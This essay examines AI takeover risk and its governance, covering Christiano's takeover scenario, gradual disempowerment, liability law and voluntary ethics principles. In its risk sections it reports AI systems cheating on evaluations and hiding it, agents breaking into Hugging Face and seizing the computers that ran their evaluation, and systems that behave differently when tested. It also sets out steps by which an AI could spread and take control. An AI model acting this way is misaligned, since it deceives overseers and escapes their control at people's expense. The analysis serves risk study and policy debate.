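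Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. Whether this would happen depends on how the system is trained. Goertzel saw no reason to think it especially likely, and suggested that researchers study the conditions for it in systems less intelligent than people. His proposal now looks sound, because developers have found related behaviour. Systems have learned to cheat and to hide it, although nobody has shown that a current system is waiting to act on a long-term plan.

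### Christiano's takeover scenario

Paul Christiano used that evidence to argue that the danger is close. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind the first widely used chatbots, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto, speaking for himself, not OpenAI.

Christiano defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as people do now. According to the transcript that podcast host Wiblin published, anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. People might survive this, but Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many would die during the transition or soon after.

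Christiano's argument starts with ordinary training. Developers reward a system for high scores, and cheating is sometimes the easiest way to get one. If they penalise the cheating they catch, the system may stop, or it may learn to cheat in ways they don't catch. In July 2026 the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to learn how their evaluation worked, and they ended up controlling the computers that ran it. Christiano asked what would happen if the systems of 2028 failed in the same way. People could then be the main obstacle to a high score, because they might discover the cheating and undo it. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) describes his sequence, in which AI takes over one company, spreads through the internet, absorbs other companies, recruits human allies, and gains strength from each step.

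Each of the four abilities could fail. People might not notice a problem, because AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour to suit, as Christiano said in remarks reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). In the same lectures, he described how people might fail to agree. A system could set groups with conflicting goals against each other, and ordinary people might not know whether the trouble came from AI or from a government or company abusing it. Competition would make agreement harder still, because a developer that expects its rivals to carry on has less reason to stop, and a government may hesitate if an adversary has already stolen the technology.

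More capable AI systems could make it hard for people to act against them. Christiano expects such systems to have advantages in hacking and persuasion and to be able to design new weapons and commandeer robots, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). They would also be difficult to shut down once they had spread to many computers. People would lose the ability to recover last, when they no longer controlled the money, machines and institutions they needed to rebuild.

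Christiano put the chance of takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real figure was much lower, since they probably won't do that, but he still called the risk "exceptionally high" with realistic policies. Some coverage dropped the condition, including El Diario de Sonora, which presented the coin flip as the chance of a takeover in the next few years. When Patel (2026) asked about the next 6 to 12 months in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published days later, Christiano said the risk over the next year was more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that AI much better than people at almost everything would arrive within a year if nobody slowed down.

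Christiano did not claim to have calculated his numbers. In the lecture transcribed by Wiblin, he said that no quantitative model gives the probability of a takeover and that there is no reference class, meaning no set of similar past events from which to take a rate. His numbers are judgements that deserve attention because he has worked on the problem for years and has seen more of the evidence than most people, but they can't settle how likely a takeover is.

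### From a local failure to a takeover

The expansion from one company's computers to the whole world is the least certain part of the scenario. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds it plausible but suspects that many people don't believe it. He lists ways it might not get that far. A system might give itself the high score and have no further use for the computers it had taken, or it might never start because of the risks. People might also notice before the damage became irreversible or too expensive to undo.

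We can't tell from the July incident which of these is likely. According to Wiblin's summary of the lectures, it followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, but the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences, so the incident is evidence that agents can get past safeguards, but not that they want complete control.

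Jerry Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer, thinks AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, but he dismisses existential risk from AI. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that it is "a made-up risk" that people fear mainly because of science fiction, and compared it to aliens landing tomorrow. He considers biological and nuclear war real existential risks. The comparison with aliens is weak because AI systems already exist and some have disobeyed instructions. Still, Kaplan is right that people told stories about machine takeovers long before they had any evidence, and that familiar scenarios can seem more likely than they are.

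A takeover also needs physical resources. In *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate* (Shapira, 2026), Israetel, an exercise scientist who expects AI to turn out well, asked how a superintelligence would ever get a thousand nuclear weapons. Data centres need electricity, cooling, repairs and replacement chips, all of which depend on people in many countries. A system that killed those people or drove them away would soon lose its computers unless robots could do all their work. Luuk's point that greater intelligence can't speed up a physical experiment also applies to building the robots.

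But an AI system would not need a robot army at the start. Human rulers depend on farmers and engineers, and keep them working with wages, persuasion and threats. An AI system with money and human allies might do the same. The physical limits therefore make rapid extinction much less likely than disempowerment, in which people would still run the power stations. As long as AI systems depend on human labour, people could also fight back by withholding it, provided that enough of them notice in time and agree to act.

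### A small group that seizes power

Solving misalignment would not stop a small group from using AI to seize power, because harmful use may begin with a system working as intended, as Sienicki and Sienicki note. A perfectly obedient system might even make a seizure easier, since it would never refuse an order.

In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power and sent troops into Moscow, but the commanders of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and their refusal helped defeat the coup within days. Dictators have needed soldiers, police, tax collectors and clerks. If AI did their work, a few people might be able to rule without their consent.

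The four abilities would fail differently here. Outsiders might not notice a plot that needed very few human participants, especially if the plotters had secretly trained a widely used system to favour them. Citizens might not agree on what had happened if the new rulers kept the old constitution and controlled the news. They might be unable to act, because a general strike would do little damage to an economy that didn't need their labour. Even a ruler's death might not restore what had been lost, because AI officials would not have to retire or take sides in a succession.

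This route has less direct evidence than the first. Nobody has used AI to seize a country, and a group that tried would face foreign armies and rival developers with similar systems. It would probably need either a large lead over those rivals or control of an existing state. An intelligence explosion could provide that lead by turning an advantage of a few months into the equivalent of several years. A leader who already governs might not need a lead, because they already have police and an army, and AI would only have to make those forces more obedient.

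### Gradual dependence

People could also lose their influence without a coup or a rogue system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems depend on people's work, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing to do it. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people's work.

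In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. People do the work that produces goods and services, and their wages let them buy what others produce. If AI did most of that work more cheaply, most people would no longer earn wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what those people wanted.

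Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures to replace people with AI. A firm whose managers check every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a person takes years to train. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but few such requirements apply to AI. And once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer will train for it, which makes the replacement more likely.

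The result might look like prosperity for a long time. If an economy grew tenfold while the share of spending that people direct fell from all of it to a fifth, people would be twice as rich as before but have less control over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the supply chains they depend on. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after AI had spread, through managing its place in society and ensuring that people's needs were still met.

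People might not notice relative disempowerment because the usual measures, such as national income, would be rising. Those who did notice might not persuade others, because companies that gained from the change could spend their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Strikes and boycotts would lose their force as businesses stopped needing people as workers and customers. Restoring human influence would require skills that a generation had never learned. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designer intends would not be enough.

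One objection is that this argument underrates formal political power. Pensioners don't work, yet politicians in many democracies are careful not to offend them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and they paid taxes for decades. Oil-rich states are a closer comparison, because a government that lives on oil revenue needs taxpayers less. Saudi Arabia has no elected national legislature. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state no longer depends much on taxing its citizens' work. But Norway still needs Norwegians as nurses, soldiers and engineers, so it doesn't test the full argument.

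*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could lead to riots, elections or bans long before people became powerless. A gradual loss of influence would therefore become irreversible only if the losses were comfortable enough, or spread out enough, that people did not resist while they could still succeed.

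### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change to come slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which factories took decades to exploit because owners had to redesign buildings, jobs and methods around it. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and spreading those products through the economy. Products can spread only as fast as organisations, laws and habits change, and they spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also think firms will have commercial reasons to avoid systems they cannot control, because such systems make expensive errors.

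If institutions are slow to adopt advanced AI, people will have years to notice problems and agree on responses. A hospital or an army that takes a decade to trust a new system can use that time to see how it fails. This is a serious objection to any scenario in which institutions hand over authority within months.

The argument from slow adoption is weaker against Christiano's scenario, which begins inside an AI company. Those companies adopt their own systems faster than almost anyone else, and a system that breaks into other computers can spread without their owners choosing to adopt it. Gradual dependence could still develop if adoption were slow. If adoption took fifty years instead of ten, people would have longer to respond, but they would face the same competitive pressures throughout. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about expensive errors would also become weaker as systems became more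 reliable, since a firm with good reasons to trust a system still gives up a little control each time it relies on it.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

Developers have direct evidence for the early steps of the first route. Current systems cheat, hide their cheating and break into computers without permission. Situational awareness is a system's knowledge that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treated this awareness as a precondition that some future systems would meet. In 2026, Christiano described systems' ability to recognize when someone is testing them as a present difficulty.

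The later steps are extrapolation. No system has tried to keep people out of power permanently, defeated a government, or prevented a recovery. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano said before the lectures that incidents like the one at Hugging Face had caused "very small-scale harms", but that irreversible ones might follow if much more powerful systems failed in the same way. For the gradual route, the evidence shows that firms are handing more work to AI, but not that people have lost political influence as a result.

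The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and which appeared in February, found that current systems lacked the abilities that a loss of control would require but were improving in some of them, such as working without supervision. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. The July incident strengthened the evidence that systems can get out of a test environment, but it added little evidence about whether they could keep evading people who were determined to stop them.

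Individual estimates range even more widely. Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In Shapira's *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, the AI designer Craig Kaplan, who disagrees with Jerry Kaplan on this question, gives 10 per cent for "P(doom)", a loose term for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Titles of other episodes of Shapira's podcast give figures of 0.1 per cent for the economist Noah Smith and 90 per cent for the researcher Steven Byrnes.

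These numbers measure different things, so their average would not be the probability of any particular outcome. Hinton's covers harm that people might recover from, while Carlsmith's covers only permanent disempowerment by misaligned systems. Christiano's even odds assume the fastest possible development. Byrnes's figure applies to the current path towards superintelligence, and "doom" has no fixed definition or deadline.

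## Prevention and remedy as ways of governing risk

Companies take most everyday risks without asking permission. A furniture maker can change the glue in its chairs tomorrow, and courts will get involved only if a chair collapses and hurts someone. This works because the company expects to pay for the injury, so a remedy available after harm also helps to prevent harm. But a company has no reason to fear damages that nobody could collect, and after a negative singularity, collecting them might be impossible.

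### How the threat of damages makes companies careful

Suppose the furniture maker faces a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would cost $1 million, and a better glue costing $5,000 would halve that chance. The glue is worth buying because it reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $10,000. A company that has to pay for the whole accident has a financial reason to buy the glue, so a regulator doesn't need to work out whether it is worthwhile.

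Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. In theory both rules lead to the same precautions, because a company under a negligence rule will take reasonable care to escape liability. But negligence is harder for a court to apply, because the court has to work out what care would have been worth its cost and how much care the company took.

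Governments can also set safety standards in advance. The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an article that a law journal published in 1984, gave four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation:

- who knows more about the risk, since liability leaves the decision to the company and regulation leaves it to officials;
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do;
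- whether it would face a lawsuit at all, since some harm is hard to trace or so widely spread that nobody sues;
- how much each system costs to run.

Liability often costs less to administer than regulation, because inspectors check companies whether or not anything has gone wrong, while a court applying a negligence rule examines a company's care only after harm occurs. Shavell (2012) later argued that this saving lets courts examine behaviour in more detail than regulators do. Liability also often has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than regulators, and AI developers know far more about their own systems than officials do. But Shavell's argument favours regulation when a company couldn't pay for the harm it caused and might never face a claim, as would be the case for a developer that caused a global disaster.

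### When the harm is larger than the company

A second paper from 1983, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the problem into a formula. A company chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where p(x) is the probability of an accident, q is the probability that someone sues if it happens, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. The term min(h, y) means whichever is smaller, because a company can't pay more than it has. Society would like the company to minimise x + p(x) × h instead. The two calculations agree only if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay for everything.

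Suppose an AI system could do $10 trillion of harm, and its developer has assets of $100 billion. A precaution costing $5 billion would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. This would reduce the expected harm to society by $90 billion, from $100 billion to $10 billion. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by only $0.9 billion, from $1 billion to $0.1 billion. Liability alone would therefore not make the precaution worthwhile for the developer, even if a court were certain to hold it responsible.

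This precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had about $556 billion or more to lose. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is worth several times that, so the threat of liability might persuade it to take the precaution. But it could still refuse one costing $80 billion, which would also be worth taking from society's point of view. Once an accident is big enough to bankrupt a company, one a hundred times worse would cost the company nothing more. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes this point about an AI system that kills a million people.

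If the disaster leaves no working court or nobody able to sue, q is zero, so the company's expected liability is zero regardless of its wealth. In the case of human extinction, its owners would still have reasons to be careful, since they would die too, but they may put more weight on their own lives and fortunes than on everyone else's.

Regulation also has a weakness in Shavell's model, because the regulator can't see how dangerous each company is and so sets a single standard that is too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell found that using regulation and liability together is usually best, since liability can push the riskier companies beyond the minimum standard. But if companies expect to pay for only a small part of the harm, liability adds nothing to regulation. Both cases could apply to the same AI developer. Liability could give it good reason to prevent a data leak but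 too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that it wouldn't have to pay for.

### Learning from accidents

Courts and regulators also use what they learn from accidents to improve the rules. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that this can't work for risks that could destroy humanity's potential, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." Instead, he wrote, people would have to foresee new threats and accept the costs of preventing them.

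Bostrom acknowledged that people can learn from milder versions of a disaster. Small meteor impacts, for example, help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. So under his argument, people can't learn from the final catastrophe, but they could still learn from lesser incidents that came first and had similar causes. He also noted that everyone benefits when the risk of extinction falls, whoever paid to reduce it, so markets are likely to provide too little protection.

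### The value of waiting

If a disaster would be too damaging to learn from by experience, people need to learn about the risk before they take it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much preserving it is worth. Developers who wait can still build later, but they can't bring the wilderness back once they have built. Waiting therefore has an extra value, which economists call "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, it arises when a decision combines uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

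Suppose a developer has an AI system that is safe with probability 0.9. Deploying it gains 10 if it is safe and costs 5 in repairs if it isn't. The expected value of deploying at once is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5, or 8.5. The developer could instead run a perfect test first, at a cost of 2, and deploy the system only if it passed. The expected value would then be 0.9 × 10 − 2, or 7, so it is better to deploy now and repair any damage.

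Now suppose the bad case permanently loses 200. Deploying at once is worth 9 − 20, or −11, but waiting is still worth 7, because the perfect test keeps a dangerous system from running. Waiting can be right even when deploying at once has a positive expected value. If the loss were 60, deploying at once would be worth 3, but waiting would still be worth 7.

Real tests miss some dangers. If the test catches only half of dangerous systems, there is a 5 per cent chance that this one is dangerous but passes, which adds an expected loss of 10. Testing the system and deploying it if it passes is then worth 9 − 10 − 2 = −3, so it is better not to deploy at all.

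| Bad case | Test | Deploy at once | Test, then deploy if it passes | Don't deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 5 to repair | Perfect | 8.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Loses 200 for good | Perfect | −11 | 7 | 0 |
| Loses 200 for good | Catches half | −11 | −3 | 0 |

With these numbers, the test would have to detect more than 65 per cent of dangerous systems to be worth running. So delaying deployment to run a weak test may not justify deploying the system afterwards.

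The argument also assumes that people learn something by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher were describing information that arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Some knowledge about AI arrives this way, for instance through research on existing systems. But developers also find faults by letting people use their products, and they would find fewer during a delay. They might learn more from a small, reversible deployment than from either waiting or a full launch, provided that it couldn't itself do irreversible harm.

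### How slowly to adopt a transformative technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extended this reasoning from one decision to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch to a new technology whose productivity grows faster than the old one's. If the technology turns out to have very harmful uses, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so more sectors should adopt the technology over time.

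They illustrated the model with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the danger takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology can't abandon it. The damage in each sector is one to five times that sector's output. Under their formula for updating beliefs, the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without any sign of danger, and to about 3 per cent after 40. If annual growth is 2.6 per cent with the new technology and 2 per cent with the old one, the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years. If growth with the new technology is 3.8 per cent, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

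In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly only when its potential damage is large. A more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the technology's output there, faster growth is a reason for that sector to adopt sooner.

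Without regulation, companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt its uses in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each use by the share of the expected damage that the company doesn't bear. If officials can't set a separate tax for each sector, they could ban the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen and leave the others unrestricted.

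The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on numbers chosen for illustration, and the paper itself urges caution, so they shouldn't be read as a timetable. The disaster in the model is also much milder than extinction, because the economy can still produce things and give up the technology in half of the affected sectors. Years without incident are reassuring only if a dangerous technology tends to show signs of danger. If a misaligned system behaved well until it was strong enough to win, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, 20 years of good behaviour would be weaker evidence of safety than it is in the formula.

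### Attempts to make liability work in advance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to change liability law so that developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He proposed strict liability, punitive damages for near misses and compulsory insurance in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (2024).

Strict liability would help people who can't show what a developer should have done differently. Under American law, as Weil describes it, someone suing for negligence must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system doesn't count. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil thinks they could do the same for training unpredictable AI systems. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would apply strict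 liability to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, and protect makers of more limited systems from it.

The usual objection to strict liability is that it discourages useful work. A developer that pays for all the harm it does but earns only part of the benefit may give up a product that would leave people better off. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it seemed that liability in that field might expand. Strict liability also does nothing about bankruptcy. In Shavell's formula, a company is already liable for any harm it causes, yet the company in the example still refused the precaution.

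Weil would address the problem of bankruptcy by charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident happens. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives or coerces patients into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer is lucky that the misalignment came to light in a way that people could survive. If training and deploying the system had carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would make the developer pay a millionth of the value of the lives extinction would have ended. At $10 million a life for eight billion people, the developer would owe $80 billion.

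*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives a formula for each victim's share of the punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm that no company could pay for. CP is this victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensation that the developer could have expected to owe. EP measures how far precautions against the victim's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1, and if they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of EP over all the injuries. Weil included the last ratio because a developer might otherwise eliminate the small accidents that act as warnings without making a catastrophe any less likely.

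The formula can still produce damages larger than the developer can pay, which is the problem it is meant to avoid. In the $10 trillion example, the expected catastrophic harm is $100 billion without the precaution and $10 billion with it. If a near miss were certain, the precaution would save the developer $90 billion in punitive damages, so the developer would be willing to spend $5 billion on it. But if a near miss had only a one-in-ten chance of happening, the court would have to charge ten times as much to keep the expected damages the same, which comes to $1 trillion without the precaution and $100 billion with it. Either sum would take everything the developer had, so the precaution would save it nothing unless it also made near misses less likely.

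Someone also has to estimate N. Weil suggests testing whether a system could cause each kind of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so, then letting a jury choose from the range of reasonable estimates. That range could be very wide for the break-in at Hugging Face, because the evidence supports both alarming and reassuring readings of what the agents did.

American law would have to change too. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't happen. The Supreme Court has said that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages more than nine times the ordinary compensation, so a patient awarded $1 million could seldom receive more than about $9 million in punitive damages. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his proposal. Legislatures could also announce the rules in advance,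 which matters if AI improves too quickly for courts to decide early cases in time.

Compulsory insurance would take effect before any accident. A developer could train or deploy a system only if an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the developer could afford, and more dangerous systems would need more cover. Weil expects this to restrain developers who underestimate the risk. But an insurer can go bankrupt too, and it has no past AI catastrophes from which to set a price. Once covered, a developer also has less reason to take care if the insurer can't observe its precautions. Requiring full cover for a $10 trillion disaster would probably amount to a ban, while a lower requirement would leave most of the harm uninsured.

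In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts several other objections. The damages he proposes don't work if a catastrophe is unlikely to come with warnings. A foreign developer may have no assets that a court can seize, and governments can often exempt themselves from liability. No court could trace a damaged election or a general race between companies back to one developer's decision. The same problem applies to gradual disempowerment, which could happen without any single company doing much harm.

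He nevertheless argued, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, against three scholars who saw liability as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. He reasoned that developers and their customers gain from risks that others bear, and that liability addresses this directly. The argument is strong for accidents that a company can pay for, but the limits he listed himself outweigh it for a catastrophe without warnings, which has to be prevented mainly by regulation.

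### Liability law in Europe and the United States

The European Union adopted new product-liability rules in 2024 for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The rules cover software, including AI, and let people claim for injury, property damage or lost data without proving negligence. A court can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes proof too difficult. But a manufacturer can generally avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. That is a large exception for systems that even their makers don't fully understand. The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

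In the United States, AI liability depends mainly on state law, and courts are still working out how older rules apply. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI, which a mother had sued after her son's suicide, to proceed. The judge did not decide whether the company was liable, but the ruling showed that a court might treat a chatbot app as a product. Weil's framework was still a proposal in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) announced that he would outline it in a talk.

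### The case against precaution

Waiting deprives people of real benefits, even though nobody can identify those people. If delaying an AI system by two years also delays a cancer drug by two years, some patients die who would have lived. In the deployment example, the loss from waiting was 2 and the gain was 10. If that loss were more than 9, even a perfect test wouldn't be worth waiting for.

Nobody knows the probabilities either. If running a perfect test loses 2 units of value and the bad case would lose 200, waiting is better than deploying at once only if the chance of the bad case is above 1 per cent. People who put that chance at 10 per cent and people who put it at 0.1 per cent will reach opposite conclusions, and existing evidence can't settle who is right. Making the loss larger doesn't solve the problem. If the loss is infinite, any chance above zero justifies any delay, and people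 could use the same reasoning against almost any new technology.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general criticism in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Strong versions of the precautionary principle require people to show that something risky is safe before they do it. Sunstein argued that such a principle gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. Closing a nuclear power station avoids the risk of a meltdown but may mean burning more coal, so the principle forbids both keeping it open and closing it. Similarly, delaying AI might leave people without a defence against the next pandemic, or give the lead to a less careful developer.

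Sunstein still thought that precaution made sense against catastrophes, provided that people also counted the costs and dangers of the precautions themselves. Bostrom took a similar view in 2002, when he wrote that the sensible core of the precautionary principle was that people have to act on their best current estimate of a risk, and that stronger versions can easily become too simple.

These criticisms count against a rule that always favours delay, but they don't show that people should wait for proof of danger. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that by the time people understand what AI systems can do, it may be too late to intervene. They compare this with closing borders in a pandemic, which does much more good before the disease has spread, when officials know least. They want governments to be able to act early and then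 change the rules as evidence comes in. Some early measures will turn out to be mistakes, but a government can lift a needless limit on AI, and the main loss will be the benefits people missed while it was in force.

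## Ethical principles and voluntary promises

Until the mid-2020s, almost no law dealt specifically with the most advanced AI systems. Researchers, companies and governments wrote principles and signed promises instead, partly because people can agree on these in months, while a law often takes years. Principles and promises also aim to prevent harm. The threat of having to pay damages can't do this reliably when the harm would bankrupt the company or leave no court to award damages.

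But a principle can't prevent anything by itself. People have to agree on it and make it specific enough to follow. The companies that matter have to adopt it and follow it even when that is expensive, and somebody has to act if they don't. Wood's principle "Maintain human oversight", for example, might lead a company to require an engineer's approval for every change that an AI system makes to the code for training its successor. This is easy with ten changes a day. With ten thousand, the company has to slow down, hire many more engineers, or let its engineers approve changes they haven't read. In that last case, the principle no longer prevents anything, even if the company still publishes it.

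### Agreement on the words

The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference in California on making AI beneficial. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, coordinated the drafting, and 5,720 people have signed the 23 principles. Under principle 23, people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation. Principle 22 is that AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Principle 18, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided", covers only weapons. A race between companies falls under principle 5, which is that developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards".

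Signing was easy in 2017, when no developer had a system to which the principles on superintelligence and self-improvement clearly applied. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's approved code, but the company could argue that principle 22 doesn't apply because it designed Claude to write software, not to improve itself. There is also no test for whether a control measure is "strict". Principle 23 would stop none of the leading developers, since they already describe their work as benefiting humanity.

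*The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* makes a similar complaint about principle 17, on respecting the social and civic processes that keep a society healthy. It argues that because people disagree about what a healthy society is, the public has to trust powerful technologists to interpret the principle reasonably.

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of guidelines in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019) and sorted their contents into 11 themes. No theme appeared in all 84 documents, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The agreement was mostly about words, so a company could sign most of these documents without learning what it had to change. For some organisations justice meant removing bias from data, and for others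 it meant sharing the benefits of AI widely. Some held developers responsible for harm and others held institutions responsible, and they disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

### Wood's 21 principles

Wood tried to close the gap between words and conduct by including enforcement in the principles themselves. Transpolitica lists them in four groups:

| Group | What its principles call for |
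|---|---|
| Goals and outcomes (six) | A goal worth having; attention to costs that fall on others, to the whole system and to extreme outcomes that past experience understates; outside reviewers and a range of viewpoints |
| Desirable solutions (six) | Products that people can understand, verify and audit, and that keep working under stress; clear information about the dangers to users and about what the designers gave up |
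| Responsible development (five) | Accountable developers, penalties for false claims, cooperation on safety, tests in simulations and human oversight |
| Evolution and enforcement (four) | Public agreement on the principles, help for companies that fall short, a halt if that fails, and laws |

The principles on goals apply before development starts, those on solutions concern the product, and those on responsible development concern the developer's behaviour. In Transpolitica's *Responsible development*, Wood objects to software licences that disclaim all responsibility for damage, and he wants penalties for companies that hide faults that an audit has found. He also thinks people should make the final decision on any serious matter, and should practise making decisions without AI so that they still can if the AI misleads them. Much of this depends on well-paid, well-informed officials,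 whom he expects the public to fund.

In Transpolitica's *Evolution and enforcement*, Wood suggests that the last four of the 21 principles are the most important because they connect aspiration with practice. They set out what should happen when a company falls short of the good conduct described in the other 17. Under these four, people should debate the principles and revise them where necessary. A company that can't meet a principle should get more staff, training or equipment. If something blocks those remedies, the company should halt development until it can comply, and the law should punish violations.

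Wood compares the halt to a practice at Toyota, where any worker who noticed a serious problem could pull a cord to stop the production line. Output fell at first, but quality and reliability improved. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Toyota paid for the stoppages but also benefited by selling better cars. An AI company that halted would pay the whole cost of lowering the risk of catastrophe for everyone, including rivals that carried on.

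Wood expects some companies to refuse for this reason, and he relies on democratic politics to overrule them. He cites as a precedent American antitrust law, which governments have used since the 1890s to restrain railways, oil companies and other powerful businesses. He admits that overruling companies would take "high calibre politics" and equally good international relations. The part of his scheme that he considers most important therefore needs legislation, and until it passes, the 21 principles are no more binding on companies than the Asilomar principles.

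### Whether a code changes decisions

Principles might still work without enforcement if they remind people what they already believe is right. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

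The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half were told that the company's culture was based on the association's code, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The others were told only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 situations, and for each chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Seven of the situations came from questions that developers had posted online.

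The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or for professionals. In one of them, a developer could take data home on a personal drive or stay late at the office to continue the work. About 84 per cent of the professionals chose to stay, whether or not they had seen the code.

With only about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The comparison group also received a reminder about ethics, which would make any effect of the code look smaller. In other fields, several similar studies found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, though others found no effect. But these were choices on a questionnaire, where doing the right thing requires no sacrifice. If a code makes little difference there, it probably makes even less when the right choice would delay a product by six months.

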